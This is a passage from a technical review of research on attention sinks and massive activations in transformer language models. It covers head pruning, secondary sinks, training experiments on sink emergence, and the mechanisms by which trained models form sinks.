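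In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) removed heads permanently instead of choosing new ones for each question. They first removed one head at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing a head that attended strongly to BOS barely changed MMLU accuracy, while removing other heads had more varied effects and sometimes lowered it.

This contrast was clearest in Gemma-3-4B, which has only 272 heads. The other two models have over 1,000 each, so removing a single head, sink or not, rarely matters. Llama-3.1-8B also has strong sinks in its early layers, where removing a head occasionally reduced accuracy.

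Sok and colleagues then removed the 12.5% of heads with the most attention on BOS, leaving the first and last layers intact. The table shows scores in percent before and after removal. The first column of results is an average over eight multiple-choice tests, and HumanEval tests code writing.

| Model | Multiple choice | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.8 → 64.1 | 39.2 → 26.3 | 34.8 → 34.1 |
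| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 → 66.9 | 49.1 → 44.5 | 36.6 → 32.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.9 → 64.3 | 86.1 → 31.7 | 75.0 → 54.3 |

These heads seem to matter little for multiple choice, but Qwen3-4B lost nearly two thirds of its score on GSM8K, where it has to write out a solution.

One possible explanation is that small errors accumulate. If removing the heads created an independent 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each token, only 37% of 100-token solutions would avoid one. Another is that some of the removed heads may be active in arithmetic, just as head 25 in Llama 2-7B is active on code, because Sok and colleagues selected heads by their attention on MMLU questions. The results fit both explanations. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions, partly because wrongly removing a single head can spoil all the text that follows.

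Attention on BOS is still a useful guide to which heads matter less. When Sok and colleagues pruned the same share of Qwen3-4B by different criteria, its GSM8K score was 31.7% with the sink criterion, 18.8% with one that uses weight size and activations, and 1.7% with weight size alone.

Removing more heads lowers accuracy further. When Llama-3.1-8B lost a quarter of its heads, its accuracy fell from 67.3% to 63.1% on multiple choice overall and from 65.3% to 52.4% on MMLU. Fu and colleagues cite these two studies as evidence that models keep their accuracy after losing more than 25% of their heads. That claim is too strong, given these drops in accuracy and the average of 12.2% of heads that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found on MMLU.

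### Whether a fixed subset of heads does the work

Fu and colleagues propose that models rely on a fixed subset of their attention heads, a pattern they call head collapse. They measure a head's importance by its average gate. They applied this measure to Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-OSS-20B (which has an explicit sink logit) and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B (which has gated attention). In all three, some heads are highly important and many have very low importance. Importance tends to be spread more unevenly across heads in larger models of the Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families.

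The coefficient of variation measures how unevenly importance is spread across the heads in a layer. It is the standard deviation of the heads' importance divided by the mean. It is 0 when all heads are equally important, and 1.15 for four heads with importance 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Averaged over layers, the coefficient rose during training and then levelled off for all three kinds of attention.

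An uneven distribution does not show that the subset is fixed. Fu and colleagues compared gates across several datasets in 2-billion-parameter models they had trained themselves. In the layer they show, the same few heads had high gates on every dataset. This is some evidence of a fixed subset, but averages can hide heads that are rarely active. A head with an average gate of 0.05 could be 5% open at every token, or fully open at one token in twenty and closed at the rest. Head 25 in Llama 2-7B would look almost inactive in an average over Wikipedia. If the inputs that a head responds to are rare, a benchmark may contain none of them, and removing the head will appear harmless.

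A low average does not show why a head is dormant. The head may have nothing relevant to add, its dormancy may be useful because it keeps tokens from mixing, or training may have failed to give it a function.

Fu and colleagues tested the last possibility by adding a term to the training loss that penalises unequal importance among the heads in a layer. They trained models of three sizes with each of the three kinds of attention, with and without this term. In all nine comparisons, the term improved predictions on held-out text and raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 0.15 to 1.40 points. Pushing the idle heads to be more active should not have helped if they had nothing useful to learn.

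Some dormant heads therefore seem to be unused capacity, though the gains are small and a more open gate does not guarantee that the head's output is useful. When Fu and colleagues applied the penalty to all heads of an already trained Qwen3-8B, training satisfied it in an unintended way, keeping the busy heads busy and opening nearly all the others to match. They solved this by exempting the most important heads in each layer from the penalty.

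### Secondary sinks

The measurements so far mainly concern the first token. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* distinguishes two kinds of sink. Primary sinks form in the same early layer as the BOS sink and last as long as it does, while secondary sinks start in later layers and often end sooner. Secondary sinks receive less attention than BOS and can occur anywhere in a text, typically on line breaks, digits or punctuation.

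The study covers 11 model families and uses a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's solutions to competition mathematics problems. It counts a token as a sink if its hidden state points in nearly the same direction as the first token's (cosine similarity above 0.95). The table gives results for some of the models on 30 of these solutions. Where secondary sinks start in several layers, it lists the most common layers.

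| Model | Primary sinks start in layer | Secondary sinks start in layer | Secondary sinks per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | none | 0 |
| phi-4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3 | 17 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 4 | 12–14 | 2,290 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 16 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4 | 22 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 | 7–9 | 1,124 |

Secondary sinks occur mostly in Qwen models and in DeepSeek models built on them. The smallest Qwen3 models have none, and neither do the CodeLlama and Mathstral models in the study. The usual description of them as middle-layer sinks does not fit every model, since nearly all of those in Qwen3-32B start in layers 7 to 9 of 64.

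The large difference between Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-Math-7B led the researchers to suggest that secondary sinks support mathematical reasoning. But the two models also differ in a position-encoding setting, so mathematical training alone may not explain the difference.

The value measurements fit the off-switch account. In the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the keys and values of tokens that later become secondary sinks have ordinary lengths up to layer 22 and are about as short as those of BOS after that. Attention on such a token therefore closes the implicit gate further.

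However, the way the study identifies sinks partly accounts for this similarity. After normalisation, two tokens whose hidden states point in the same direction have the same value. At a cosine similarity of 0.95, the directions still differ by 18 degrees, so the values can still differ somewhat. The researchers did not remove any heads or set the values of secondary sinks to zero, and they leave open the effect on the model's answers.

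They also suggest that secondary sinks compensate for the weaker BOS sink in the middle layers. This can only be part of the explanation, because tokens before a secondary sink cannot attend to it. In one solution, the DeepSeek model's secondary sinks were at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530, so the primary sinks were the only sinks available to more than a thousand tokens.

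## What training experiments show about when sinks emerge

In controlled training runs, a transformer starts without an attention sink and develops one as it learns. These runs change one setting at a time, and they show that the optimiser settings, the data and the loss all affect how many heads develop a sink. Comparing released models rarely shows what makes a sink form, because the models usually differ in several ways at once.

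### The first systematic runs

Gu and colleagues published the first systematic study of this kind in 2024. Their models follow the LLaMA2 design but have only 10 layers, 8 heads per layer and about 60 million parameters, not counting embeddings. They trained each model for 20,000 steps of a million tokens on a 5-billion-token sample, or about four passes through the data. In the default run, the sink emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the sink rate reached 18% by the end.

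The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, had a large effect. The loss in the table measures how badly a model predicts held-out text, so lower is better.

| Learning rate | Steps | Sink rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 10,000 | 23.4% | 3.79 |
| 0.0008 | 20,000 | 32.2% | 3.70 |
| 0.0004 (default) | 20,000 | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| 0.0002 | 20,000 | 11.2% | 3.78 |
| 0.0002 | 40,000 | 16.8% | 3.68 |
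| 0.0001 | 20,000 | 2.9% | 3.92 |
| 0.0001 | 80,000 | 6.3% | 3.67 |

A lower learning rate led to fewer sink heads even when the model trained for proportionally longer. The run with the lowest loss had a sink rate of 6%, so a small model can learn well with few sinks.

Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, also affects the sink rate. The rate was 15% without weight decay, 18% at the default of 0.1 and 41% at 0.5, where it peaked. It fell to 6% at 2.0, and at 5.0 the sink disappeared because the model hardly learned. The loss was slightly worse at 0.5 than at the default, 3.80 compared with 3.73. Batch size had almost no effect on the sink rate.

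Gu and colleagues also trained models on less data for the same number of steps. With 50 or 100 million tokens, the sink rate stayed below 1%. They attribute the low rate to the amount of data and not to overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. But the two explanations are hard to separate, because these runs began to overfit between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when the sink emerged in the default run.

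### Moving the sink

Training can also determine which token becomes the sink. When Gu and colleagues put the same token at the second position of every training sequence, that position had a sink rate of 69% and the first position had none. A fixed token at the third position had much the same effect. A fixed token at the first position raised that position's sink rate from 18% to 74%. A fixed token probably makes a good sink because its key varies little from text to text, so heads can easily learn to give it a high score.

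A sink can form on an uninformative token. Replacing the first token of each training sequence with a random one raised the sink rate to 27%. When the first two tokens were random, the sink moved to the second position, with a rate of 14% there and 2% at the first. With more random tokens, the sink tended to disappear.

Changing the loss had a similar effect. In one run, the first five tokens formed a prefix that the model did not have to predict. A single token still became the sink, but it could be any of the five.

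Gu and colleagues also trained models in which each token could attend only to a fixed number of preceding tokens. The first token of the text was still the sink for all tokens that could attend to it. Tokens too far from it typically had no sink, even though each had an earliest token it could attend to. Being the earliest available token is therefore not enough to make a token a sink. When the fixed number was small, no sink emerged.

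### Runs with seven billion parameters

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models more than a hundred times larger. They give the training budget as 100 billion tokens, but the batch size and number of steps they list multiply to only 10 billion. Their sink rate uses the usual cut-off of 0.3 and 64-token inputs, but it counts a head if any token in the first half of the input exceeds the cut-off.

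The table shows how changes to the optimisation affected their models. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is again better.

| Change from the baseline | Perplexity | Sink rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (learning rate 0.0003) | 10.1 | 46.0% |
| Learning rate 0.000075 | 11.8 | 18.6% |
| Learning rate 0.00015 | 10.7 | 31.8% |
| Learning rate 0.0006 | 10.0 | 51.5% |
| Learning rate 0.0012 | 10.2 | 39.2% |
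| Learning rate kept constant after warm-up | 10.7 | 56.8% |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% |
| Twice as many training tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the sink rate is a good indicator of how healthy the optimisation is. Most of the table supports this, since poorly chosen learning rates and a lack of weight decay lowered the sink rate and raised perplexity. The constant learning rate is an exception, which they list among the favourable settings because it raised the sink rate, even though it clearly worsened perplexity.

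Gu and colleagues' small models fit this conclusion less well. Their best model had one of the lowest sink rates, and increasing weight decay to 0.5 made the loss worse but more than doubled the sink rate. The sink rate may indicate whether a familiar training recipe is working, but it is not a reliable way to compare models trained with different recipes.

Head dimension had the largest effect of any architectural setting that Sun and colleagues varied within ordinary attention. They varied it in two sets of runs. In one, every layer had 32 heads, so smaller heads also reduced total attention capacity. In the other, they added heads to keep total capacity the same.

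| Head dimension | Sink rate with 32 heads | Sink rate at constant capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.1% | 11.0% (512 heads) |
| 16 | 9.8% | 30.8% (256 heads) |
| 32 | 27.9% | 41.1% (128 heads) |
| 64 | 37.7% | 44.1% (64 heads) |
| 128 | 46.0% | 46.0% (32 heads) |
| 256 | – | 52.1% (16 heads) |

Their explanation is that a head can raise the sink's score without raising other keys' scores if the sink's key points in a direction the other keys don't use, and a head with few dimensions has little room for such a direction.

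Gu and colleagues found no clear trend when they divided the same capacity among 1, 2, 4 or 8 heads per layer, with sink rates of 20%, 13%, 11% and 18%. This need not contradict the larger runs, because the heads in these models had between 96 and 768 dimensions, a range in which head dimension seems to matter less. The metric is also coarse here, since the model with one head per layer has only ten heads and each counts for ten percentage points.

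### Which positions the loss covers

Sun and colleagues also varied the positions at which the model had to predict the next token. When the loss covered positions 1 to 256, 1 to 1,024 or 1 to 4,096, the sink rate was between 42% and 46%. When it covered only positions 1,024 to 4,096, the rate fell to 13%, with no change in perplexity from the baseline. The rate fell to 1% when the loss covered only positions 2,048 to 4,096.

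They conclude that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction. A head that attends to nearby words can put its remaining attention on the first token and so ignore distant text. However, they measured the sink rate on 64-token inputs, and the loss skipped all of those positions. The result shows that few heads have a sink at positions where the model wasn't trained to predict, but heads might still use one at position 3,000.

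Rizwan and colleagues changed the loss even more in their SinkProbe study. They trained models with eight layers, four heads per layer and about a million parameters on a laptop, for 1,500 steps on 96-token inputs. Each input contained four key-value pairs among filler symbols and ended with one of the keys. The model had to answer with the matching value. The loss covered both the answer and next-token prediction at every position in the main runs, but only the answer in the control runs. Everything else was the same, including the three random seeds.

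| Loss covers | Sink mass, by seed | Average | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every position | 0.455, 0.089, 0.405 | 0.316 | 32.0% |
| Only the answer | 0.051, 0.046, 0.050 | 0.049 | 33.3% |

An even split of attention would give a sink mass of about 0.044, so the control models have practically no sink. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that the training objective, not the architecture, produces the sink. They attribute the sink to positions where a head must produce an output but has nothing useful to read.

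However, the control also had much less to learn from, because its loss covered only 24,000 answers over the whole run, compared with more than two million predictions in the main runs. Since sinks emerge only after enough training, this could explain part of the result. The equal task scores do not rule this out, because neither kind of model learned the task well. Guessing any one of the four values in the input would be correct 25% of the time.

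The runs by Sun and colleagues are less open to this objection. Their loss on positions 1,024 to 4,096 still covers three quarters of the text, and the model predicted as well as the baseline. Together, the two studies make a good case that sinks depend on where a model has to make predictions. But both mostly measured attention at positions the loss excluded, so neither shows what heads do at the positions the loss included.

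### How much chance matters in small models

The three main runs of Rizwan and colleagues differ only in their random seed, yet their sink masses range from 0.089 to 0.455. A single run at this size is therefore weak evidence for the effect of a setting. In a preliminary test with one seed, the sink mass was 0.095 when 15% of the filler was random and 0.438 when half of it was. Rizwan and colleagues take this as a sign that sinks grow when there is less worth attending to. But these two values differ by about as much as the sink masses in the main runs, so chance could explain the difference.

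Their comparison of architectures has the same problem. The sink mass was 0.261 in a model with gated attention and about 0.2 in two models that replace most softmax layers with linear attention, a method that uses less compute and keeps a summary of fixed size. These differences from 0.316 are all smaller than the spread across seeds. The two linear-attention models also answered only 6% of the questions correctly, below the 8% expected from guessing.

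The study's title is a question about contexts of a million tokens, but its longest test used 768. Rizwan and colleagues say that experiments on models as small as theirs cannot answer that question. They also report that bias towards certain input positions does not track sink mass, citing the gated model, which has less sink mass but, they say, a stronger preference for the end of 768-token inputs. Their figures contradict this example, because the gated model's recall was only 0.2 points higher in the last quarter of the input than in the first, compared with 15.2 points for the ordinary model.

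Chance may matter less in larger models. Both Gu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues report only one value per setting, so the spread between seeds is unknown. But the four runs in which Gu and colleagues varied only the batch size had sink rates between 16.2% and 18.2%. If results varied between seeds as much as they did in the million-parameter models, that range would probably have been wider.

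### Position encoding and self-attention

Sinks can form without position encoding, even though they are usually at the first position. Gu and colleagues trained models with six encoding schemes, including none at all, and all of them developed sinks. The rates ranged from 18% for rotary encoding, which most current models use, to 36% for a relative encoding that made training difficult. The model without any encoding had a rate of 20%.

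Kiya and colleagues tested the same idea in already trained models. Rotary encoding rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. The researchers gave the first token's key the rotation of a random later position. The table shows the sink rates for inputs without BOS from this test and from their experiment in which the token at position 16 attends only to itself, as the first token always does.

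| Model | Position 1, normal | Position 1, key moved | Position 16, normal | Position 16, attending only to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93% | 93% | 1% | 84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92% | 91% | 0% | 74% |
| Qwen2-7B | 82% | 79% | 0% | 51% |
| Pythia-1B | 73% | 75% | 0% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 3% | 15% | 4% | 15% |

Moving the key hardly changed the sink rate, except in Mistral-7B, where it rose. Forcing a token to attend only to itself created a sink in every model, though a weak one in Mistral-7B. Kiya and colleagues suggest that the model responds to a token whose attention output contains only its own value, rather than the mixture of values that other tokens receive.

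They tested this explanation with inputs that repeat one token, where every output equals that token's value without any forcing. When they inserted a different token near the beginning, sinks and massive activations appeared at the positions before it and subsided after it. This happened consistently in three of the five models, but in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1B it depended on the tokens chosen. The explanation also fits the training runs with a limited window, because the earliest token visible to a later query has already mixed in values from older tokens.

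### Sinks in the checkpoints of larger models

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examines published checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about a billion of its seven billion parameters for each token. Xu counts a head as a sink head if the first token receives at least 30 times the average attention on other tokens. With Xu's 256-token inputs, the first token needs only about 11% of a query's attention to reach that threshold, so this criterion is looser than the usual sink rate.

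In Pythia 1B, no head met the criterion after 1.1 billion training tokens. The share of heads that did was 11% after 6.3 billion tokens, 30% after 21 billion and 58% at the end of training, after 300 billion. In OLMo 1B, the share rose from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints 147 billion tokens apart. Xu describes this as a sharp transition, but the change could have been gradual.

Sinks became widespread long after the models had learned to copy. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In OLMo 1B, they had formed by 23 billion tokens, but sink heads did not make up half of the heads until after 117 billion. Some early induction heads later turned into sink heads, and removing them then no longer harmed copying, as the off-switch account predicts for heads that have become dormant.

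Sinks formed first in the middle layers and then spread. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) likewise reports a sharp rise in middle and late layers for a model with the Pythia-410M design. None of Xu's three models had a sink head in its first two layers at any checkpoint, and Xu calls this a property of the architecture.

Measurements by Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, suggest that whether the first two layers have sinks depends on the input. The paper reports sink rates for Llama-3.1-8B averaged over all layers, and again excluding the first layer or the first two. The differences between these averages imply that, with BOS, about 37% of heads in the first layer and 99% in the second are sink heads. Without BOS, both shares are close to zero. Xu's test sequences begin with filler tokens, so they resemble the case without BOS. The first two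 layers can have sinks, but apparently only when the first token is recognisable by itself.

Peng and colleagues also tried to make sinks form sooner. One method removes the loss at the BOS position, so the model does not have to predict the first word from BOS. The other reserves some channels of the hidden state for the first position. Both methods accelerated sink formation and improved the trained models. But they also change what the model can store at the first position, so the earlier sink may not have caused the improvement. Gated attention, which largely removes sinks, performed about as well in their comparison.

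### How massive activations grow and shrink

Massive activations usually occur on the sink token, but they develop differently from sinks during training. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) studied massive activations in Pythia checkpoints and in three models of their own, with 51 to 380 million parameters.

Chance determines which channels of the hidden state become largest on the sink token. Three versions of Pythia-410M trained with different random seeds have no channel in common among their three largest. In the standard version, the three channels that end up largest were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000 and remained so. Between step 16,000 and the end of training, their share of the hidden state's squared length on the sink token rose from 55% to 99%.

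These channels partly substitute for each other. At step 16,000, removing any one of the three lowered attention on the sink by at most 0.015, while removing all three lowered it by 0.08. Suppressing a single channel may therefore leave the sink largely intact.

The largest activation typically rises to a peak and then declines. McClendon and colleagues explain the peak as a balance between two forces on the weights that write to the channel. The optimiser makes these weights grow, and weight decay shrinks them in proportion to their size. Let $m$ be the size of the activation and $\lambda$ the weight decay coefficient. If the weights are proportional to $m$ and the optimiser's push weakens as $c/m$, where $c$ is a constant, growth stops when

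$$\frac{c}{m} = \lambda m, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m_{\text{peak}} = \sqrt{c/\lambda}$$

Quadrupling the weight decay should then halve the peak. In runs with different values of $\lambda$, the peak scaled as $\lambda$ to a power between $-0.51$ and $-0.57$, close to the $-0.5$ in the formula. McClendon and colleagues chose the form $c/m$ to match this result, so the agreement is not an independent test. But a push of this form also implies that the weights grow with the square root of time before the peak, and the researchers observed this growth too.

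To test the role of weight decay directly, the researchers continued training a model from a checkpoint near the peak. Without weight decay, the median entry of the sink token's hidden state kept rising. With weight decay, the median fell by 11% even at a constant learning rate, while the largest entry only levelled off. The decline remains unexplained because, at ordinary weight decay, the weights kept growing while the activation they produced shrank.

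The size of the sink token's hidden state also affects learning at that token. Because of normalisation, a larger root mean square means a smaller gradient, which the optimiser uses to update the weights. When McClendon and colleagues removed large channels one at a time, the gradient changed roughly as expected from the root mean square of the whole hidden state. The largest channel had no effect beyond its contribution to the root mean square.

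The seven-billion-parameter runs by Sun and colleagues confirm that the size of a massive activation is a poor predictor of the strength of the sink. Without weight decay, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, while the sink rate fell from 46% to 34%. With twice as many training tokens, the largest activation fell to 1,848 and the sink rate rose to 63%.

### Where the runs agree and differ

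In both the small and large runs, sinks become more common with longer training and, up to a point, with a higher learning rate. Removing weight decay makes them less common in both but does not prevent them.

Sink rates differ widely, from 18% in Gu and colleagues' default model to over 90% in released Llama models. Model size may explain part of the gap, since a one-billion-parameter model that Gu and colleagues trained had a rate of 45%. But they also found sinks in a released Pythia model with only 14 million parameters, and among five families of released models, only Pythia had clearly stronger sinks at larger sizes. Training length probably matters more, because the experimental models were trained on far fewer tokens than the released ones.

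The studies also give different figures for when sinks emerge, and much of the difference comes from how they define emergence. Gu and colleagues report when the sink rate first rises, which is at one to two billion tokens. Xu reports when half of all heads have become sink heads, and the main figures for OLMo and OLMoE are in the hundreds of billions of tokens. The first sink head in OLMo 1B had already appeared by 10 billion tokens.

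## How a trained model builds a sink

In trained Llama and Qwen models, the first token becomes a sink through a series of steps starting in the early layers. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention changes it differently from other tokens. A feed-forward block amplifies this difference into massive activations, and normalisation then produces nearly the same vector whatever the text. The key matrices turn that vector into a nearly fixed key, and the queries in sink heads give this key a high score. Sun and colleagues traced these steps in seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Interventions support some of the steps, but the evidence for the others comes only from measurements.

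### How attention marks the first token

Since the first token gives itself all of its attention, each head's output for it is simply its own value. Let $\hat{h}_1$ be its normalised hidden state, and let $W_V^{(h)}$ and $W_O^{(h)}$ be the value and output matrices of head $h$. The attention block then adds

$$\sum_{h} W_O^{(h)} W_V^{(h)}\, \hat{h}_1 = M \hat{h}_1$$

The matrix $M$ depends only on the weights, so the block applies the same linear map to the first token of every text, whereas later tokens receive a mixture of values that varies with the context. Training can therefore shape $M$ to turn almost any first token towards one direction.

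Sun and colleagues tried every token in the vocabulary at the first position. In all seven models, over 98% of the tokens developed massive activations there. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training text, whose initial vectors had hardly changed during training. At later positions, tokens rarely developed massive activations.

When Kiya and colleagues forced the sixteenth token to attend only to itself, a sink formed in all five models, which shows that this step is causal. Forcing self-attention in only the first three layers produced 90% to 93% of the sink rate they got by forcing it in every layer, while forcing it in three middle or three late layers had almost no effect. Forcing it in the first layer alone was nearly enough in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1B but did very little in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B.

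*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov et al., 2025) describes how Llama 2 identifies the first token. In the model's first layer, a token's query and key are nearly at right angles, so heads attend more to other tokens than to the current one. The first token, however, can attend only to itself. After this layer, a single feed-forward neuron perfectly separates first tokens from later ones.

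This explanation predicts errors that Yona and colleagues then observed. A mixture of identical values is the same as a single value, so a long run of one repeated word should look like a first token. In Llama 2, the hidden states of many repeated words did grow almost as long as that of BOS. Many tokens depend on a single head to mark them as first, and two different tokens that depend on the same head can also be marked by mistake. In the input "Sch Com", both tokens had unusually long hidden states. Yona and colleagues found this first-layer behaviour only in Llama 2, so other models must mark the first token in some other way.

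### How one or two blocks create massive activations

The feed-forward blocks of these models multiply two linear functions of the same input $x$:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\left(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\, x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\, x)\right)$$

SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. Sun and colleagues found that it has little effect on tokens that are about to develop massive activations. In the neurons responsible, the gate and up weights also point in nearly the same direction, so their product is close to a square. The output in a massive channel $k$ is then roughly

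$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\, (s \cdot x)^2 = \lambda_k\, d \cos^2\theta$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the hidden state, $s$ is a direction of length 1, $\theta$ is the angle between $s$ and $x$, and $\lambda_k$ is a large constant. (Sun and colleagues print the last expression with $\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, which doesn't follow from the square.) With $d = 4{,}096$, a cosine of 0.1 gives $41\lambda_k$ and a cosine of 0.9 gives $3{,}318\lambda_k$. A token that early attention has turned towards $s$ therefore receives a very large update, and most others receive little.

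The massive channels share nearly the same $s$. That explains why they grow together and in fixed proportions, which the constants $\lambda_k$ determine.

The residual stream is a running sum, so the massive activations persist until another block cancels them. The blocks in between typically add values to these channels that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations. Near the end of the model, one or more blocks cancel the activations by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign. The table counts layers from 1.

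| Model | Layers | Massive activations appear in layer | Cancelled in layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4 and 5 | 27 and 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 5 | 45 to 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

Without this cancellation, the normalisation before the final prediction would shrink everything else in the first token's hidden state.

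To test the amplification directly, Yona and colleagues zeroed one or two neurons in an early feed-forward block of LLaMA-1, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. The hidden state of BOS became much shorter. One of the neurons in Llama 2 was number 7890 in the second layer. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, singled out the same neuron because its weights are exceptionally large, and found that only the first token activates it strongly. This is good evidence that a few neurons cause the massive activations. But Yona and colleagues did not measure attention after zeroing the neurons, so their test does not show whether the sink weakened too.

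*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes massive activations to one layer in each model, which is layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. The normalisation before that layer's feed-forward block makes the first token's vector longer than the others, because its large entries are multiplied by large learned gains. The feed-forward block then amplifies the vector much further.

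Their tests suggest that "single" is too strong. When they removed the feed-forward block of that layer, a large activation still appeared in the middle layers, though it faded later. When they removed only the normalisation before the block, the massive activation remained but was smaller. Sun and colleagues also report two amplifying layers in Qwen2.5-7B, while Shi and colleagues report only one. For Llama-3.1-8B, Shi and colleagues name layer 6, but the study of secondary sinks found that primary sinks start in layer 1. Different ways of numbering layers cannot explain such a large gap.

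### How normalisation leads to a fixed key

Each attention block normalises the hidden state before it computes keys. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 entries, of which one is 2,000, one is −1,000 and the rest are 0.2. Its root mean square is 34.9, so RMSNorm without the learned gain turns these entries into 57.2, −28.6 and 0.006. Doubling the two massive entries would still leave them at 57.2 and −28.6 after normalisation, so increasing a massive activation beyond a certain point doesn't make the sink stronger.

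The resulting vector is almost the same for every token with massive activations, because the proportions between the massive channels are fixed. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found that the hidden states of such tokens differed before the amplifying block but had cosine similarities close to 1 after it. Li and colleagues measured the first token in the next layer of the same model, after normalisation and gain, and found that one channel had a magnitude of 1.26, compared with an average of 0.005.

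A key is a linear function of this vector, so only the few key weights that multiply the massive channels matter. Sun and colleagues report that the keys of sink tokens typically vary in only one or two dimensions, although a key in Llama 2 7B has 128. A head can then learn queries that give this almost fixed key a higher score than the others in nearly any text.

The evidence for this last step is correlational. Sun and colleagues compared one sink head with one ordinary head in a two-dimensional t-SNE plot of queries and keys. The sink head's queries lay closer to the sink's key than to other keys, but t-SNE does not preserve distances reliably. Li and colleagues found that heads whose query matrix is strongly aligned with the sink's key give it a positive score for almost every token. A positive score is not enough to produce a sink, because it must also exceed the log-sum-exp of the other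 tokens' scores. Neither group changed the alignment to see whether the sink disappeared.

### Why full stops and line breaks can follow the same path

Sun and colleagues propose that a full stop in the middle of a text attends to itself even though the causal mask also lets it attend to earlier tokens. The initial vectors of delimiters such as full stops and line breaks point in nearly the same direction as the learned gain of the first normalisation. The normalisation therefore multiplies their largest entries by its largest gains, which makes them longer than the vectors of other tokens. As a result, several early heads attend from the delimiter to itself regardless of the preceding text. The delimiter's attention output is then close to its own value, as for the first token, and the same feed-forward block can amplify it.

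The experiment with forced self-attention makes this explanation plausible. But Kiya and colleagues leave open whether it accounts for natural sinks in the middle of a text, and Sun and colleagues did not block delimiters' self-attention to test this. The explanation is also incomplete. In LLaMA2-7B, only the first full stop or line break develops massive activations, but every full stop should if delimiters attended to themselves regardless of context.

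### Sinks without massive activations

Massive activations help produce sinks in these models, but a model can form sinks without them. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with three changes to normalisation. Sandwich normalisation adds a second RMSNorm at the output of each block, which limits how much the block can add to the residual stream. A variant normalises the input to attention only for the queries and keys. DynamicTanh replaces normalisation with a function that squashes each entry separately, so a huge entry cannot shrink the others. In three further runs, they replaced the feed-forward blocks.

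| Model | Perplexity | Sink rate | Peak activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalisation | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, queries and keys only | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Feed-forward blocks with GeLU | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Linear feed-forward blocks | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Attention blocks only | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

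All three normalisation changes reduced the peak by more than 85% without raising perplexity, and the sink rate stayed above 40%. The DynamicTanh model had more sink heads than the baseline, even though it cannot use massive activations to produce a sparse vector. Its sink was still the first token, but Sun and colleagues did not trace how this sink forms.

The two lowest peaks are the strongest evidence. A peak of 520 may still count as massive under the 2024 definition, depending on the median. Sun and colleagues report one run per setting. Their results show that a model can learn a sink without massive activations, but not that the sink in an existing Llama model would remain if its massive activations were removed.

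They take the low peak in the queries-and-keys variant as confirmation that massive activations mainly serve to influence queries and keys. But the values in that variant come from hidden states that have not been normalised, so a massive activation could give the sink a huge value and prevent it from switching heads off. Training would then suppress massive activations even if they were useful for the keys, which would also explain the low peak.

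The order in which sinks and massive activations appear also varies. Kiya and colleagues moved BOS to the sixteenth position and found that massive activations appeared in the second layer of Llama-2-7B and the sink in the third, while in Mistral-7B the sink came first. In Llama-3.1-8B, sinks also come first when BOS is in its usual place. Nearly all heads in that model's second layer are sink heads, judging by figures from Peng and colleagues, and attention comes before the feed-forward block in each layer. Heads can therefore recognise BOS without amplification.

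Massive activations can also occur with few sinks. When Sun and colleagues computed the training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096, few heads had a sink on short inputs, but the peak activation rose to 38,470, about ten times the baseline. Heads may still have used the massive activations at later positions. Inputs of one repeated token give a clearer example. No position can stand out as a sink in these inputs, yet Kiya and colleagues found massive activations at every position in Llama-3.2-3B.

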